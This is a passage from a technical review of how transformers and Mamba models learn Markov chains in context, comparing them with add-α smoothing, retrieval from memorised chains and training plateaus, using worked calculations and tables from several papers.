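The same tradeoff between depth and convolution appears on ordinary text, though it is weaker. In a small Mamba language model, removing the convolution raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 27.55 to 30.68. In a larger model with 12 layers, perplexity rose only from 21.38 to 21.46. Bondaschi and colleagues suggest that the other layers take over the convolution's role.

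### How much of the loss depends on the constant

The loss in these experiments is averaged over every position, so it can reveal the smoothing constant only if a wrong constant adds enough loss in total. When a row of the transition matrix is drawn from one prior and the predictor uses the posterior mean under another, the total extra loss over all visits to that row is at most the KL divergence from the first prior to the second, and it approaches that value as the visits accumulate.

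For two tokens the uniform prior has density 1, and the Krichevsky–Trofimov prior has density 1/(π√(p(1 − p))). The divergence is

∫₀¹ log(π√(p(1 − p))) dp = log π − 1 ≈ 0.145 nats

That is the total extra loss per row from adding 1/2 instead of 1, however long the sequence, and more than half of it comes from the first eleven predictions. An order-1 chain on two tokens has two rows, so the extra loss is at most 0.29 nats for the whole sequence, or less than 0.0006 per position over 512 tokens. At order 4 there are 16 rows, and the bound is about 0.0045 per position. The gaps in average loss that Bondaschi and colleagues plot can distinguish a network that counts transitions from one that does not, but they cannot reveal differences this small, at least at order 1.

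Their plot of predicted probabilities along a single sequence is more sensitive to the smoothing constant because it shows the early positions. After one visit to a state, for instance, Laplace's rule gives the observed token a probability of 2/3 and the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule gives it 3/4. However, one sequence is a small sample, and the model's weights provide better evidence about the constant.

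### Counting in one Mamba layer

Bondaschi and colleagues prove that one layer of a simplified Mamba can compute the add-α estimator exactly for order-1 chains, for any vocabulary size and any positive α. The simplified model keeps the token vectors, the convolution, the recurrent state and a final linear map. Its state H is a matrix, which at step t becomes

Hₜ = aₜHₜ₋₁ + x̃ₜbₜᵀ

The layer then reads the state by multiplying it by a vector cₜ. With a suitable choice of weights, these operations maintain a table of transition counts:

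1. The convolution, with a window of two tokens, makes bₜ a marker for the previous token and x̃ₜ a marker for the current one.
2. Their product x̃ₜbₜᵀ is a matrix with a single 1, in the cell for the transition that has just occurred. With aₜ = 1 nothing fades, so H holds the count of every transition so far.
3. The vector cₜ marks the current token, so Hₜcₜ picks out the counts of what has followed it.
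4. The final linear map adds α to each of these counts, and dividing by their sum gives the add-α estimate.

A window of one token would not be enough. Bondaschi and colleagues compare the sequences 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Both contain three of each token and end in 1, so a model that adds up information about single tokens reaches the same state after either and makes the same prediction. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/4 that the next token is 1 after the first sequence, and 3/4 after the second. An order-k chain requires a window of at least k + 1 tokens, and k + 1 was sufficient in their experiments.

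The trained weights resemble the construction. In the simplified model, aₜ stays close to 1 at every position, and the contributions of transitions from other contexts fall to nearly zero. The part of the output that does not depend on the counts converges to 1 for both tokens, which is the optimal constant. The final division cancels any common factor, so this constant equals one imaginary observation only if each real transition also adds 1, as it does in the construction. If so, the constant is more direct evidence for Laplace's rule than any of the loss comparisons. However, this evidence comes from a simplified Mamba and does not show what the constant is in a transformer.

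A further test shows that aₜ controls the model's memory. Bondaschi and colleagues added a third token that appears with probability 0.01 and marks the start of a new chain. The best strategy is then to discard all counts whenever this token appears. In the trained Mamba, aₜ dropped to 0 at those tokens and stayed at 1 elsewhere.

The theorem covers only order 1, and the good results at orders 2 to 4 are experimental. The theorem also replaces the usual softmax with simple division, so the network doesn't have to produce logarithms of counts. For two tokens, a more compact version uses two-dimensional vectors. It works because the numbers of 0→1 and 1→0 transitions differ by at most one, so either count can replace the other. Its output can be made arbitrarily close to the add-α estimate, although the formula differs slightly on some sequences. The same architecture can therefore make nearly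 the same predictions using two different sets of computations.

Memory sets a more basic limit. Because a recurrent model cannot tell which context will come up later, it has to store an estimate for every one. Bondaschi and colleagues show that if a recurrent model's state has d numbers of p bits each, and its predictions stay within ε of Laplace's rule on long two-token sequences of order k, then

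d · p ≥ 2ᵏ(1 − 3ε) log₂(1/ε)

With ε = 0.01, order 4 requires about 103 bits, which fits in four 32-bit numbers. Order 10 requires about 6,600 bits, or more than 200 32-bit numbers. The bound holds at any depth. It does not apply to a transformer, which keeps the sequence itself and searches it once the context is known. Rajaraman and colleagues give a three-layer transformer construction whose width grows only linearly with the order. At the low orders in these experiments, Mamba's memory was large enough, and its predictions were more accurate than the transformer's.

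### A match without the training prior

With two tokens, each row of the transition matrix has one free probability. Bondaschi and colleagues trained Mamba only on rows where this probability was between 0 and 0.5, then tested it on rows where the probability was between 0.5 and 1. The test loss still converged to the optimum, although Mamba's early predictions differed from Laplace's rule. The average absolute difference between their probabilities was 0.378 at the first position, 0.098 after 50 tokens, 0.007 after 100 and 0.001 after 300.

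The large early error is expected after training on the lower half, but the later agreement is more surprising. Under a prior that rules out every value above 0.5, the posterior mean cannot exceed 0.5, whatever the sequence contains. A predictor that is Bayes-optimal for those training chains could therefore never approach the correct answer on the test rows. Mamba did approach it, so it was not computing the posterior mean for its training distribution. A rule based on counts, with some influence from the training rows that fades as evidence accumulates, fits these results better.

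### Thirty tokens and sparse rows

In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) repeat the order-1 experiment with 30 tokens and sparse rows drawn from a Dirichlet prior with α = 0.1. They train their standard transformer, which has two layers with one head each, an MLP and 128-dimensional vectors, on sequences of 1,000 tokens. They compare its loss over the last 20 steps with the losses of the add-0.1 estimator and an oracle given the transition matrix. The transformer does well on chains like those in training.

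Networks with a hidden size of up to 32 failed to learn the solution. Their loss levelled off far from it however many training chains were available, and their attention remained mostly uniform. Edelman and colleagues had found a hidden size of 16 sufficient for two or three tokens. Their hand-built network uses three dimensions per vocabulary item, which comes to 6 or 9 in their experiments but 90 for a vocabulary of 30. A network can pack tokens into fewer dimensions, with some interference, but the count suggests why the necessary width grows with the vocabulary.

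Lepage and colleagues also built a four-layer version with two heads per layer, but on the standard task it was no better than two layers with one head. They built it for a variant of the task in which every sequence gets its own random token vectors. On this variant, the network at first developed no induction heads. It learned to count only after the researchers padded each vector with zeros, to give the network spare room, and increased its capacity. Even then, its predictions were slightly worse than the estimator's.

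This task exposes a wrong constant much better than that of Edelman and colleagues, even though its sequences are ten times longer. In a thousand tokens, each context appears 33 times on average and has 30 possible next tokens. Suppose six tokens followed a context 15, 8, 4, 3, 2 and 1 times, and the other 24 never did. The add-0.1 estimator gives those 24 tokens a total probability of 7%, and Laplace's rule gives them 38%. The divergence from the add-0.1 estimate to Laplace's is 0.27 nats, large enough to show on almost any graph. A network that added 0.2 instead of 0.1 would differ by only 0.017 nats. Lepage and colleagues do not compare the network with any estimator that uses the wrong constant, and they do not test for errors that small.

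When the test rows come from a prior with a larger α, the standard network's error increases considerably, while the error of the estimator, which uses the correct α each time, stays roughly constant. This result is consistent with a network that always adds 0.1, but also with many other predictors fitted to sparse rows. D'Angelo and colleagues test smoothing more directly, on prompts where each context appears only a few times, and find that transformers given a beginning-of-sequence token match the add-α optimum when the rows are independent.

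## Training on one chain or a limited set of chains

The add-α estimator is the right standard of comparison only when every training sequence comes from a new chain. If all the sequences come from one chain, a network can do better by storing that chain's transition probabilities in its weights, and the counts in the prompt add no information. In an intermediate case, researchers fix a set of chains before training and pick one at random for each sequence. The network can store the transition probabilities of the whole set, but it needs the prompt to infer which chain generated the sequence.

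### Two priors, two predictors

Suppose the set contains M chains with transition matrices T₁, …, T_M, and chain i comes up with probability pᵢ. The Bayes-optimal prediction after a prompt x that ends in context u is still a posterior mean, but the prior now puts all its weight on M points:

P(m | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · Tᵢ(m | u), where wᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ · ∏ Tᵢ(m′ | v)^N(v, m′)

The product runs over all contexts v and tokens m′, and it equals the probability of the prompt's transitions under chain i. For endless fresh chains from a Dirichlet prior, it is the add-α estimate:

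P(m | x) = (N(u, m) + α) / (N(u) + α|V|)

Both formulas depend on the prompt through its counts. The finite-set predictor uses them only to weight the stored chains, and counts from every context help with this. The Dirichlet predictor uses only the counts for the current context.

In this example, two chains on the tokens A and B are equally likely. Chain 1 repeats the current token with probability 0.9, and chain 2 repeats it with probability 0.5. The prompt is A, A, A, A, B. Its four transitions have probability 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 under chain 1 and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 under chain 2, which gives the chains weights of 0.538 and 0.462. The probability of another B is therefore 0.538 × 0.9 + 0.462 × 0.5 = 0.715. Laplace's rule gives 0.5, because nothing has followed B yet. If the training sequences come from these two chains, the expected log loss on this prediction is 0.096 nats higher with Laplace's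 rule than with the weighted average.

On a chain outside the set, the finite-set predictor can get worse as the prompt gets longer. Suppose a new chain repeats the current token with probability 0.7. Before any transitions, the finite-set prediction happens to be exactly right, because 0.7 is the average of 0.9 and 0.5. As transitions accumulate, the weight moves to chain 2, which is closer to the new chain in KL divergence, and the prediction settles at 0.5. The predictor's regret rises from zero to 0.082 nats, while the regret of Laplace's rule falls towards zero.

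### One small chain

Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) analyse the simplest case in *Attention with Markov*, a single two-token chain fixed throughout training. The chain moves from 0 to 1 with probability p and from 1 to 0 with probability q, so in the long run a fraction p/(p + q) of the tokens are 1s. Their transformer has one layer and one attention head. It doesn't need attention for this task, because the best prediction depends only on the current token, and the layer adds its output to that token's vector. They prove that for every p and q, some setting of the weights produces the true transition probabilities and so reaches the lowest possible loss.

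Whether training finds such a setting depends partly on weight tying, the common practice of using the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. Makkuva and colleagues prove that when weights are tied and p + q > 1, there is also a bad local minimum where the network ignores its input and always assigns the token 1 its stationary probability.

When p + q > 1, a 1 is less likely after a 1 than after a 0. Near the bad minimum, the token vectors are close to zero, and the current token affects the output mainly through the squared length of the vector that marks a 1. A squared length cannot be negative, so a small change can only make a 1 more likely after a 1, while lowering the loss requires making it less likely. Without tying, the input and output vectors can point in opposite directions, so the bad minimum becomes a saddle point, from which small changes can lower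 the loss.

The experiments match the theory. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the network learned the true probabilities with or without tying, and attention supplied only about 1% of the length of the vector that the layer passed on. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the tied network gave 1 a probability of about 0.385 after either token, although the correct values are 0.5 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 1. This error raises the loss by only 0.047 nats per token. The untied network learned the correct values. Tied networks with two or more layers did too, after their loss plateaued at the stationary level and then fell to the optimum.

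In the trained weights, the output vector had shrunk to a length of about 0.01, so a fixed bias term set the prediction and the prompt had almost no influence on it. An estimator that counts single tokens would also give 1 a probability close to 0.385 on a long prompt, but it would get that value from the prompt.

Order-2 chains were harder to learn. Makkuva and colleagues interleaved two order-1 chains, so that the next token depends only on the token before the current one. Even with p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, networks of every depth they tried ended up predicting the stationary distribution, with or without weight tying, and an extensive search over training settings did not help. Limiting attention to recent tokens helped. A one-layer network succeeded when it could attend to the last 40 tokens but failed with 100, and deeper networks needed narrower windows.

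Edelman and colleagues' two-layer networks did learn order-2 chains, even though each sequence came from a new chain. One possible explanation for the difference is that interleaving removes an intermediate step. In a typical random order-2 chain, the current token alone helps somewhat to predict the next, so a network can improve by learning pairs before triples. In the interleaved chain, the current token and the next are independent, so learning pairs does not improve its predictions. Makkuva and colleagues do not test this explanation.

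### One source with many contexts

A model of a two-token chain of order 1 needs to store only two probabilities. In *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) use single sources, some with a million or more contexts. In each run they create one random n-gram model (a chain of order n − 1), sample 50,000 training strings of about 40 tokens each, and train a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture on them for ten epochs. They then estimate the KL divergence from the true model to the trained one on 30,000 strings that are not in the training data. This divergence is measured over whole strings, so it is much larger than the per-token values in earlier sections.

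The baselines include maximum likelihood, add-λ smoothing (also called add-α) and two classical methods that mix in estimates from shorter contexts. These estimators take their counts from the training strings and use the prompt only for the current context. Svete and colleagues also train a neural n-gram model, a small feed-forward network whose input is the last n − 1 tokens.

There are two main kinds of source. In an arbitrary source, every row is an independent draw from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1. In a source with shared parameters, each token has a random vector. A random matrix turns the vectors of the context tokens into scores for the next token, and a softmax converts the scores to probabilities, so contexts with tokens in common have related rows. The table gives divergences averaged over five random sources of each kind, using the best configuration of each method.

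| Source | Tokens | Classical estimators | Transformer | Neural n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary, n = 4 | 16 | 1.9 | 11.0 | 40.0 |
| Arbitrary, n = 6 | 8 | 3.0 | 67.1 | 60.9 |
| Arbitrary, n = 6 | 16 | 50.4 | 86.4 | 90.0 |
| Shared, n = 6 | 16 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Shared, n = 4 | 256 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| Shared, n = 8 | 256 | 67.6 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| Shared, n = 12 | 256 | 89.9 | 34.0 | 11.2 |

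On arbitrary bigram sources, every divergence for the transformer and the classical estimators was within about 0.5 of zero, so neither had a clear advantage. The classical estimators won at n = 4 and n = 6. The rows of these sources are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.1, and Svete and colleagues include 0.1 among the values they try for λ. Add-0.1 smoothing is therefore the Bayes-optimal use of the training data, apart from the fixed chance of ending a string. Since this win was expected, the size of the gap is more informative than which method won.

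At n = 6 the gap is very large. Uniform guessing on the eight-token source would give a divergence of about 55 nats, or 79 bits, over a string of 40 tokens, so a transformer with a divergence of 67 had learned very little about the rows. Lack of storage doesn't explain this, because the source has about 230,000 free probabilities (seven for each of 32,768 contexts) and the transformers had between 500,000 and 4 million weights. Each context also appears about 60 times on average in the training strings. But the rows are independent, so a network can't generalise from one to another, and ten passes over the data may have been too few to fit each row separately.

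With shared parameters, the transformer outperformed the classical estimators only when the context was long. At n = 4 the classical estimators were still slightly ahead for vocabularies of 64, 128 and 256 tokens. At n = 8 and n = 12 the transformer's divergence was about a quarter to two fifths of theirs. The neural n-gram model did better still, but it had the advantage of being designed with the correct context length. The transformer's best results at these lengths relied on sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that can give a position a weight of exactly zero. For n = 12 and 256 tokens, the divergence was 47.8 with softmax and 34.0 with sparsemax.

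Svete and colleagues conclude that transformers learn a source well only if it has shared parameters. However, sources with shared parameters are also more predictable than arbitrary ones, which makes comparisons between the two kinds harder to interpret than comparisons within one. With the normally distributed random matrices that Svete and colleagues describe, the scores at n = 6 have a standard deviation of about 36, so most rows put nearly all their probability on one token. This makes the task easier for every method. The classical estimators cannot exploit shared parameters directly, yet their divergence for 16 tokens is 50.4 on arbitrary sources and 3.1 on shared ones.

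### From four chains to two thousand

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) vary the number of training chains from 4 to 2,048. Each chain has ten tokens, and the rows of its transition matrix are drawn from a uniform Dirichlet distribution. The main model is a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of 512 tokens. They test it on the training chains and on new chains from the same distribution, and compare its predictions with those of four reference predictors.

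| Reference | What it counts in the prompt | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | Single tokens | An average of the stored rows for the current token, with more weight on chains whose stationary distribution fits the counts |
| Bigram retrieval | Pairs | The same kind of average, with more weight on chains whose transition matrix fits the pairs |
| Unigram inference | Single tokens | The relative frequency of each token |
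| Bigram inference | Pairs | Laplace's rule |

Bigram retrieval is the finite-set predictor, which is optimal for the training data except that it ignores the small amount of information in the first token. Unigram retrieval uses only single-token counts to identify the chain but still predicts from a transition row, so a network can make good bigram predictions without counting pairs in the prompt.

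Park and colleagues first use two tests that do not depend on these formulas. The first test shuffles the prompt, which destroys the information in pairs of adjacent tokens but preserves the single-token counts, so it should harm only predictions that rely on pairs. The second test detects retrieval by giving the model a prompt from a new chain and checking whether its output is closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of random ones. Both tests divide the training conditions into regions, and in each region the predictor they indicate is also the one closest to the model's output.

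Networks trained on few chains relied on retrieval and did poorly on new chains. When measured after 839 training steps, the error on new chains fell slowly as the number of training chains increased to 64, then dropped abruptly. With more than 64, the networks did almost as well on new chains as on the training chains.

Longer training could reverse this. With 128 chains, the error on new chains dropped after about 600 steps but later rose, while the error on the training chains kept falling. With 64 chains, the model moved from single-token frequencies to Laplace's rule and then, after about 1,000 steps, gradually to bigram retrieval. The first of these changes also happens when the model trains on an unlimited supply of new chains. Park and colleagues see such reversals mainly between 32 and 1,024 chains.

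Retrieval eventually replaces counting because it has lower loss on the training chains. In a 400-token prompt, each of the ten contexts occurs about 40 times, and the average regret of Laplace's rule is still about 0.08 nats. A few dozen transitions are usually enough to identify the right chain, even among 2,048, and after that the regret of the finite-set predictor is close to zero. For these training data, counting is therefore the best strategy only among those that do not require storing the set, which at 2,048 chains contains more than 184,000 free probabilities.

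Park and colleagues fit the model's output as a weighted average of the four references, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, and the fits are close. They fit the weights only on sequences from the training chains, but the same weights also predict the model's error on new chains, including its fall and later rise. They also find neurons in the second layer's MLP whose outputs resemble rows of the stored matrices. Such neurons are present after the model has returned to retrieval, but not while it follows Laplace's rule.

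The number of chains needed before a network switches to counting depends partly on the network. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains, 1,024, before it counted pairs. When Park and colleagues trained networks of different widths for the same number of steps, the wider ones seemed better at learning to count, but with equal computation, the smaller ones learned to count more readily. Position encoding also matters. With learned position vectors and 128 chains, the network kept using unigram retrieval for much longer.

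Park and colleagues report that, for two-token chains, retrieval prevailed over counting even with 2,048 chains. That result is hard to interpret because the two bigram references make almost the same predictions. A two-token chain has two free probabilities, so 2,048 chains cover the possibilities densely. After 400 tokens, around twenty stored chains typically remain plausible, and their weighted average differs from the prediction of Laplace's rule by only about half a percentage point. Ten-token chains have 90 free probabilities each, so the stored chains are far apart, and retrieval and counting make very different predictions.

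### Relabelling the tokens

Lepage and colleagues find a similar threshold with 30 tokens and sparse rows. They vary the hidden size from 8 to 512 and the number of training chains from 1 to 10,000, and test only on new chains. With few chains, the larger networks memorised the training chains, so their training loss was low but their loss on new chains increased. With many chains and a large enough hidden size, the networks abruptly switched to estimating the transition probabilities from the prompt, and the attention pattern of an induction head appeared. These networks were trained for 10,000 steps. Park and colleagues trained for more than 100,000, and a threshold found in a short run may rise with further training.

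One chain is sufficient for training if the tokens are randomly relabelled before each sequence. Lepage and colleagues permute the 30 tokens, so that a transition from token 4 to token 9 might become one from 17 to 2. Memorizing the probability of a particular transition then no longer helps the network. A network trained on a single relabelled matrix performed comparably on new chains to one trained on fresh matrices throughout.

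This set is also finite, but it contains 30! (about 2.7 × 10³²) relabelled versions of one matrix. The Bayes-optimal predictor for these data would store the matrix, infer the permutation from the prompt and then predict with the exact probabilities. A sequence of 1,000 tokens is ample for identifying the permutation. However, the network's good performance on unrelated matrices suggests that it learned to count transitions in the prompt instead, which is less accurate on its training data but much easier to carry out.

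Lepage and colleagues' other scheme, which draws random token vectors for each sequence, also lets the network handle vocabularies of a different size. When a network trained on 30 tokens was tested on chains with more than twice as many, its error tracked that of the add-α estimator but was slightly higher. A network that learns its token vectors in the ordinary way has none for the extra tokens, and it did worse even on chains with fewer tokens than in training. Random vectors also reduced how much error grew on less sparse rows, although they made predictions slightly worse on rows like those in training.

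### Why the preferred predictor changes

The mixture model in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also gives a quantitative account of these changes. Its memorising predictor has the finite set as its prior, and its generalising predictor has the distribution behind the set. Their weights depend on how well each predictor fits the training data and how complex it is. After t training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are

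η = γ · t^(1 − a) · ΔL − ΔK

Here ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training sources, and ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity. To estimate complexity, the researchers compress the code and data each predictor needs and take the smallest file size. A fitted exponent, β, converts these sizes into the penalty. Two other fitted constants, γ and a, set how quickly evidence accumulates during training. The memorising predictor receives a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

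Early in training the penalty dominates and the network generalises. The loss term keeps growing, however, and the two predictors have equal weight at

t* = (ΔK / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1 − a))

A larger set of sources takes more storage, which increases ΔK. It also makes the memorising predictor more like the generalising one, which reduces ΔL. Both effects delay the reversal, and the exponent amplifies them because it is greater than 1. With a = 0.5, for example, doubling ΔK/ΔL makes t* four times as long. The formula therefore predicts that the time to reversal grows faster than the number of sources and becomes practically infinite when the two predictors agree.

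The researchers test the account on draws from urns (order-0 sources) and on linear regression and classification. On the urns, the mixture's predictions have a mean rank correlation of 0.97 with the network's. The time to reversal does grow faster than the number of urns, but the last two measured reversals depart from the predicted curve. Wider networks memorise more, as in Park and colleagues' experiments, and have a lower fitted complexity penalty.

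The formula has not yet been tested directly on Markov chains, where there are at least four competing predictors. The researchers expect that it would be straightforward to add the choice between unigram and bigram statistics. Park and colleagues' two-token result may be a problem. With 2,048 chains, ΔL is tiny and ΔK is large, so the formula favours counting where they report retrieval. But the predictors are so close in that case that labelling the behaviour as counting or retrieval may mean little.

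Predictors may cooperate as well as compete. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a different task, which a network can solve either from its weights or from the prompt. The paper finds that the network ends up with a strategy that combines the two, and that cooperation between strategies may be what lets in-context learning appear before it fades.

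## Predictions during training: from unigram to bigram statistics

A two-layer transformer trained on sequences that each come from a new random Markov chain eventually learns to predict from bigram counts. Its predictions first stay close to single-token frequencies for a long stretch, then change to bigram predictions within a short time. Memorisation cannot explain the change, because there is no fixed set of chains to store. The explanations proposed so far concern how the two layers depend on each other during training and how flat the loss is around the unigram strategy.

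### Three phases and a plateau

To follow a network's strategy during training, researchers save checkpoints of its weights at intervals and compute the KL divergence between each checkpoint's output on test prompts and that of several fixed predictors. Edelman and colleagues do this on order-1 chains with uniform, unigram and bigram strategies as the predictors. The network begins near the uniform distribution. Its divergence from the other two strategies then drops quickly, much further for unigram than for bigram, and the test loss levels off near that of the unigram strategy. After a long period of slight improvement, the loss drops rapidly a second time. The divergence from the bigram strategy now falls while the divergence from the unigram strategy rises, which shows a change of strategy that the loss curve alone could not reveal.

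Ten networks with different random seeds all went through the same phases, but their loss dropped at different times. Averaging their loss curves would make the drops look more gradual than they are in any one network.

Most of the possible improvement comes in the first drop in loss. On long sequences from two-token chains, this drop reduces the gap between the network's loss and the lowest possible loss from about 0.21 nats to about 0.08, or by roughly 60%.

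During training, as at the end, the divergences show which statistic the network uses more clearly than they show its exact rule. Suppose a predictor weights each token in proportion to its position, so that the last of 100 tokens counts a hundred times as much as the first. On independent tokens of two equally likely kinds, its average divergence from plain frequencies is about 0.002 nats. A network in the unigram phase could therefore favour recent tokens this strongly and still be hard to distinguish from one that counts all tokens equally.

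Edelman and colleagues find four phases on order-2 chains with prompts of 200 tokens. The three-headed network's predictions are closest first to the uniform distribution, then to unigrams, bigrams and finally trigrams, with long plateaus and sudden drops between phases.

Attention maps are consistent with the first and last phases. Attention is uniform at the start of training. By the end, each position in the first layer attends to the previous token, and the second layer attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. The maps are harder to interpret in between because the second layer's attention depends on the first layer's output, so the second layer's weights could be nearly right while its attention pattern still looks quite different from the final one.

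### A minimal model of the two layers

To study the order of learning mathematically, Edelman and colleagues reduce the transformer to two adjustable parts. A vector v plays the role of the first layer and says how much weight to give to each distance back. A matrix W plays the role of the second layer and says how well the current token matches the token found there. At position p, the score for token i as the next token is

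score(i) = Σₛ Σ_d v(d) · W(x(p), x(s − d))

The first sum runs over the positions s ≤ p where token i occurred, and the second over distances d = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For each s and d, the model adds the entry of W for the current token and the token d places before s. The attention has no softmax, so the score is a plain weighted count.

Both strategies correspond to simple settings.

| Strategy | v | W | Score of token i |
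|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | v(0) = 1, all others 0 | Every entry 1 | How often i has occurred |
| Bigram | v(1) = 1, all others 0 | 1 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | How often i has followed the current token |

In the bigram setting, an occurrence of i counts only if the token just before it equals the current token. In the unigram setting, every pair of tokens matches equally well, so v has little effect. Moving all of v's weight to d = 1 would only drop the first token from the count.

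### The first two gradient steps

Edelman and colleagues calculate how gradient descent changes this model on two-token chains, starting with all entries of v equal and all entries of W equal. Their margin loss is linear in the scores during these steps, so each weight moves in proportion to how much it raises the score of the true next token above the average score.

In the first step, all four entries of W grow, but the two on the diagonal grow about four times as much (their coefficients are 0.045 and 0.011). In sequences where A is common, the current and next tokens are both usually A. Raising W(A, A) adds to each token's score in proportion to its own count and to the number of As before its occurrences. Both numbers are large for A, so the change strongly favours A, which is usually the correct prediction. Raising W(A, B) has a similar effect, but multiplied by the number of Bs, which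 is small in these sequences. To leading order, the diagonal entries therefore grow more because token frequencies differ between chains, not because of adjacent pairs.

The same step barely distinguishes the entries of v. Because the entries of W are equal, the model adds the same amount whatever token it finds d places back, so every v(d) multiplies a token count. The entries of v differ only because tokens near the start have few tokens before them. In a 100-token sequence, 5,050 pairs of positions contribute to the update to v(0), 4,950 to the update to v(1), and 1,275 to the update to v(50). The current position gets the largest update, but it is only 2% larger than the update for the previous position.

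In the second step W has a heavier diagonal, so it matters which token the model finds. An occurrence of i now adds more to the score when the token d places before it equals the current token. For d = 1 this is the bigram count. The formulas of Edelman and colleagues, with a sign error in one printed term corrected, give these coefficients for the extra push on long sequences:

| Distance back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
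|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra push on v(d) | 0.102 | 0.125 | 0.089 | 0.105 | 0.089 |

The previous position now has the largest coefficient. Its advantage over the current position is about 22%, which on long enough sequences outweighs the current position's small initial lead. Because the two parts multiply each other, the model cannot learn which distance is useful until W has begun to distinguish matching tokens from others.

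The table also contains an odd prediction. Looking back three places gets a larger push than looking back two, although neither helps in the final solution. The reason is that some chains tend to alternate. If each token repeats with probability 0.1, the token one step after an A is another A 10% of the time, the token two steps after it 82% of the time, and the token three steps after it 24% of the time. Odd distances point in the right direction for such a chain and even distances mislead. In chains that tend to repeat their tokens, every distance points the right way, so odd distances do better on average. (Edelman and colleagues number the entries of v from 1, so in their notation the even ones grow.)

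Edelman and colleagues see the same alternation in real transformers when they measure how strongly the first layer's relative position encoding favours each distance. It appears at short distances, shortly before the second drop in the loss. The final solution gives no reason to expect it, so it is fairly good evidence that the simplified gradients capture something about how the first layer learns.

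Edelman and colleagues find clearly that the second layer learns first in the minimal model, but less clearly in the full transformer. The minimal model also spends little or no time near the unigram strategy when they train it in the ordinary way. This may be partly because W starts at zero in these experiments. The first step then leaves v unchanged and makes the diagonal entries of W four times as large as the others, so W never resembles the uniform matrix of the unigram setting. The calculation accounts for the order in which the parts learn, but it doesn't predict how long a transformer will stay on the plateau.

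Edelman and colleagues prove that two training steps can be enough to reach the bigram strategy, but their proof needs a special schedule. The second step uses only chains whose rows are mirror images close to (0.5, 0.5), and weight decay strong enough to remove the old weights.

### Does the unigram phase delay learning?

To test whether the plateau is a useful step towards counting pairs or a distraction, Edelman and colleagues train on two-token chains and vary how informative single-token frequencies are. They draw the probability of moving from A to A uniformly, then draw the probability of moving from B to A from a range within 0.2 of a target. At one extreme, the target equals the first probability, so the two rows of the transition matrix are nearly equal and single-token frequencies are close to optimal. At the other extreme, the target is one minus the first probability, so both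 tokens are about equally common in every chain and the unigram strategy does little better than uniform guessing.

The networks trained on mirror-image rows learned much faster and did not stay long on a plateau, even when Edelman and colleagues tested them on the original distribution, with independent rows. That test excludes the shortcut of counting how often any token repeats. A network could use this count to pool the evidence from both contexts on mirror-image chains, but it would do badly on chains whose rows are unrelated.

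The gradient calculation is consistent with the result. When the rows are exact mirror images, the large first-step update to v disappears, leaving a much smaller one in the opposite direction that is largest for the current position. To leading order, the off-diagonal entries of W do not change, so nothing drives the model towards the unigram setting.

The experiment shows that a network can learn to count pairs without first passing through a long unigram phase. It is weaker evidence that the unigram phase causes the delay, because changing the chains also changes how much counting pairs lowers the loss. On exact mirror-image chains, moving from single-token frequencies to the true transition matrix lowers the loss by log 2 − 1/2, or 0.19 nats, compared with 0.08 on the original chains. This larger gain might lead a network to learn pairs sooner even if the unigram solution did not slow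 learning. The two rows of the transition matrix are also no longer independent, so each transition gives information about both. Edelman and colleagues say only that the simpler solution "may" slow learning. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to vary how useful single-token frequencies are while keeping the gain from counting pairs fixed.

### Why training slows near simpler estimators

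*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains plateaus for chains of any order and vocabularies of any size. It shows that the weights implementing a lower-order estimator are near-stationary points of the loss. The gradient there is close to zero, so each training step changes the weights very little, even though better solutions exist.

Their theorem concerns a simplified two-layer transformer. The first layer attends by position alone, with a separate head for each distance back. The second layer has one head, which compares contexts and averages the tokens that followed the matches. The network keeps the outputs of different heads in separate parts of the vector instead of adding them together. Suppose the weights implement the maximum-likelihood estimator that uses the last j tokens, where j is smaller than the order of the chain. Let πⱼ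 be the true distribution of the next token given only those j tokens, π̂ⱼ the frequencies counted in the prompt, T the prompt length, and c the scale of the attention scores. The size of the gradient is then

√c · E[O(‖πⱼ − π̂ⱼ‖²)] + O(T√c · e^(−c))

The first term is the estimator's sampling error, and the second is the error from attention that is not perfectly selective. Both vanish when T and c go to infinity together. Varre and colleagues write that the first term decays exponentially in T, but this looks too optimistic, because the expected squared error of a relative frequency shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of observations. The limit is still zero when c grows in proportion to T, but convergence is much slower.

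The argument starts from a formula for the gradient. For any weight θ, the derivative of the expected log loss is

E[Σₘ (Q(m) − π(m)) · ∂ log Q(m)/∂θ]

where Q is the network's prediction and π the true transition row. Each term is a prediction error multiplied by the sensitivity of the prediction to that weight.

Suppose a network predicts an order-2 chain on A and B from the current token alone. After an A, B follows with probability 0.9 if the token before was also A and 0.1 if it was B, and the two cases are equally common. The network gives B a probability of 0.5, which is 0.4 too low in the first case and 0.4 too high in the second. These errors cancel in the average gradient unless changing some weight affects the prediction differently depending on the earlier token.

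At the lower-order estimator, no weight has such an effect, for two reasons. First, the head that would fetch the older token outputs zero, and the second layer doesn't use that part of the vector. These two settings are multiplied together, so changing either one alone has no first-order effect. Second, when a softmax attention weight is close to zero, so is its derivative, and only the matching positions contribute to the gradient. These positions share the same recent tokens, so the older token doesn't affect the sensitivity.

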